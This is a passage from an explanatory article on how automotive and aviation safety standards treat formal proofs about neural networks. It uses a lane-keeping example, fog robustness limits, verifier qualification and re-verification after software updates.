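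The most useful rule in ISO/PAS 8800 for formal verification is that if an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system. A verified region could supply this information precisely. Hawkins suggests that the engineers might respond by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog, which would change the ODD.

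### Revisions under way

ISO is planning a series of full international standards on AI safety in road vehicles. In March 2026, it abandoned a proposed second part of the existing specification. ISO lists 7 October 2026 as the registration date for two parts of the new series, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Work on a separate report of worked applications began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

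A third edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation. DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-6* lists the software part as a working draft, in a project that began in October 2024. UL, a safety certifier, forecast in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would appear in 2027 and adapt the software part to machine learning. Until then, ISO/PAS 8800 remains the main ISO guidance on AI components in cars.

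### A standard for proofs about neural networks

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission do have a standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2, but it isn't specific to vehicles. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) explain how to choose and apply these methods to prove robustness. They name four properties, which could apply to the lane-keeping feature as follows:

| Property | What it describes | Possible example |
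|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Fog hardly changes the steering |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | The steering responds when the road bends |
| Relevance | How much one input affects the output compared with the others | Lane markings matter more than the sky |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can reach certain states | The car can't leave its lane |

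A note on sensitivity appears to be wrong. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its output when an input change is informative, while the 2022 draft had the opposite meaning.

An ordinary verifier can check stability in the sense of whether the output changes by less than a threshold. Finding the largest domain on which the network is stable is also a stability problem, but it is closer to the search for safe regions.

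ISO/IEC define a domain as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment, which links the terms used to describe an ODD to the network's input space. The attributes must be clearly defined, and the training data should represent the inputs the network will receive in use. A domain is bounded if it has finitely many members, so the small steering network's input space is bounded even though it is vast.

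The user still has to choose the attributes, their limits and the acceptable change in output. ISO/IEC acknowledge that meaningful limits are harder to define when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. They suggest proxies, such as rotating a picture of a car by up to five degrees, but the resulting proof covers only rotations of that one picture. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and still have to solve the specification problem alone.

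### How aviation gives the network its own ODD

Since the 2010s, the software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 have given aircraft developers an official way to use proofs about conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes the standards' emphasis on sound methods and concludes that soundness should extend to the rounding of numbers.

For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses different terms from the car industry. It calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for the machine-learning component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the objective that connects the two, DA-03, under which a developer should define the parameters of the component's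 ODD and trace them, where applicable, to parameters of the operational domain.

The component's ODD has to be more detailed than the operational domain. Developers use its ranges and distributions to judge whether their data are complete, and to define what the component does with unfamiliar inputs. In the lane-keeping example, the operational domain would include fog with visibility of at least 150 metres. The component's ODD might add that a lane marking 60 metres ahead can lose up to 70 percent of its contrast. The manufacturer would then have to document how the visibility limit leads to the contrast limit, a link that a verifier needs. EASA leaves the method to the developer.

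#### What ForMuLA verified

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on an industrial neural network in the ForMuLA project and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, and maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. According to Cofer, the team checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. He uses "stability" for small disturbances around the training data and "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the ODD. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises, so stronger signs of wear, for example, should never lengthen the predicted life.

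EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. The project didn't recommend particular tools. It is encouraging that a regulator took part, but the task was favourable because a wrong estimate would reach a maintenance crew rather than the controls of an aircraft.

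Cofer also describes how the verifier Marabou was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou showed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but that it could fail to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. An assessor would want to know about such a failure even if the network had passed its ordinary tests.

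#### Where the aviation rules stand

Cofer recommends starting with functions whose failure would do little harm, or with networks that take a few numbers with clear limits, "not images". For these networks, developers could use formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to justify the claim that there is no unintended behaviour. Christensen and colleagues check collision-avoidance networks point by point, an extreme form of the dense-data approach, and argue that this removes the need for a separate verification campaign after training.

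The aviation standards body EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a process standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a consultation on the draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

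### Why is road practice different?

Aviation is ahead in guidance so far, but not in certified networks. Network size explains part of this lead, because the networks that aviation engineers have verified are small, while a car's perception system is beyond current verifiers. But aviation faces the same obstacle when it uses cameras, and Cofer ranks vision among the hardest aircraft functions to verify. Size also can't explain why road standards offer so little guidance on small networks, such as a cruise controller with five inputs.

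The variety of a car's surroundings matters more, because it causes the specification problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that even listing small regions around every training example would be impractical, since a data set may have hundreds of millions of examples. A collision-avoidance system receives distances, angles and speeds, so its developers can write down its whole domain. An aircraft that lands by camera has nearly the same problem as a car, which suggests that the problem depends on the type of input, not the industry.

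The best explanation for the difference between the rules is that road authorities judge how the complete vehicle behaves, while EASA sets objectives for the machine-learning component itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 rests on the assumption that someone has already turned the vehicle's risk target into measurable requirements for its AI component. The paper says this hasn't happened for Level 3 systems. Without such a requirement, a manufacturer may prove that fog changes the steering by less than 0.09 degrees and still not know whether that is good enough.

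Access to the weights is a weaker explanation of the difference between the standards. An outside assessor may not have the weights, but the developer does and can run the verifier itself. Companies and researchers can also cooperate, as they did on Audi's motorway network and Elbit's wildfire detector. The lack of recognised tools is a real obstacle in both industries. Roy and colleagues found that even the common query language had no precise meaning before its second version. Because both industries face this obstacle, it helps to explain why neither relies on such proofs, but not why their standards differ.

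### How a proof could support a road-vehicle safety case

For the lane-keeping feature, a manufacturer might make this claim: for every clear picture in a stated set, fog with visibility of at least 150 metres changes the network's steering by no more than 0.09 degrees. By the earlier formula, that is about the largest lasting error the car can tolerate at 100 km/h. The verifier would establish the claim for the mathematical fog, and the rest of the safety case would have to support the assumptions that connect it to the road:

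| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The fog equation matches what the camera records | Paired pictures and visibility measurements from a test track |
| The clear pictures represent the roads in the ODD | A sampling plan and a separate set of recorded drives |
| The car corrects small steering errors in time | Closed-loop analysis, simulation and track tests |
| The car runs the network that the verifier analysed | File checks and tests of the arithmetic on the car's computer |
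| The feature stops before the fog gets too thick | Measured errors and delays of the fog monitor |

An assessor should be able to see which rows rely on proof and which on samples. In this example, only the central claim would have a proof, and the second row would be especially hard to support.

#### Qualifying the verifier

The manufacturer must also justify its trust in the verifier. Under ISO 26262, engineers classify a software tool into levels based on whether its malfunction could introduce or conceal a dangerous error and how likely they are to notice the malfunction. In NVIDIA's process, the supplier AdaCore qualifies tools at the two more demanding levels for software up to ASIL D. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on confidence in the tools used to develop AI.

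A neural network verifier would probably fall into the most demanding class. A false proof could let a dangerous network into the car, and ordinary tests might miss the mistake because the proof also covers inputs the tests don't try. If the verifier produced checkable proofs, engineers could concentrate on qualifying the simpler checker rather than the verifier.

#### What happens after a software update?

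A proof applies to one exact set of weights. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it has to run the verifier again, even if the new version passes all the old tests. Running the verifier may take minutes for a small network, whereas rebuilding a record of driving in fog could take years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval, so the manufacturer could make the new proof a condition of releasing an update.

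The old proof can sometimes be reused. Suppose it showed that fog changes the old network's steering by at most $T$, and that the old and new networks differ by at most $m$ on every clear and foggy picture in the set. Then

$$|f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{fog}}) - f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{clear}})| \le T + 2m$$

because the update can shift the steering by $m$ in each picture. With $T = 0.06$ degrees and $m = 0.01$ degrees, the new limit is 0.08 degrees, which is still within 0.09. But the manufacturer has to prove the value of $m$ for the whole set, not just measure it on samples, and this may take as long as a new proof of the original property.

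The evidence for the fog equation would still apply after retraining, because it concerns the camera and the weather. If the manufacturer changed the camera instead, the proof about the unchanged network would still be correct, but the manufacturer would need new evidence that the pictures covered by the proof match those from the car. If an updated network has a proof only down to 180 metres of visibility, the manufacturer can delay the update, look for other evidence or raise the ODD's visibility limit.

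### Has any approval relied on such a proof?

No publicly documented approval of a road vehicle or an aircraft appears to have relied on a formal proof about a neural network. Manufacturers usually keep their safety cases confidential, so such a proof may exist without outsiders knowing. ForMuLA is the clearest public case of a regulator examining formal methods on an industrial network, but it was a research project and did not certify the bearing estimator.
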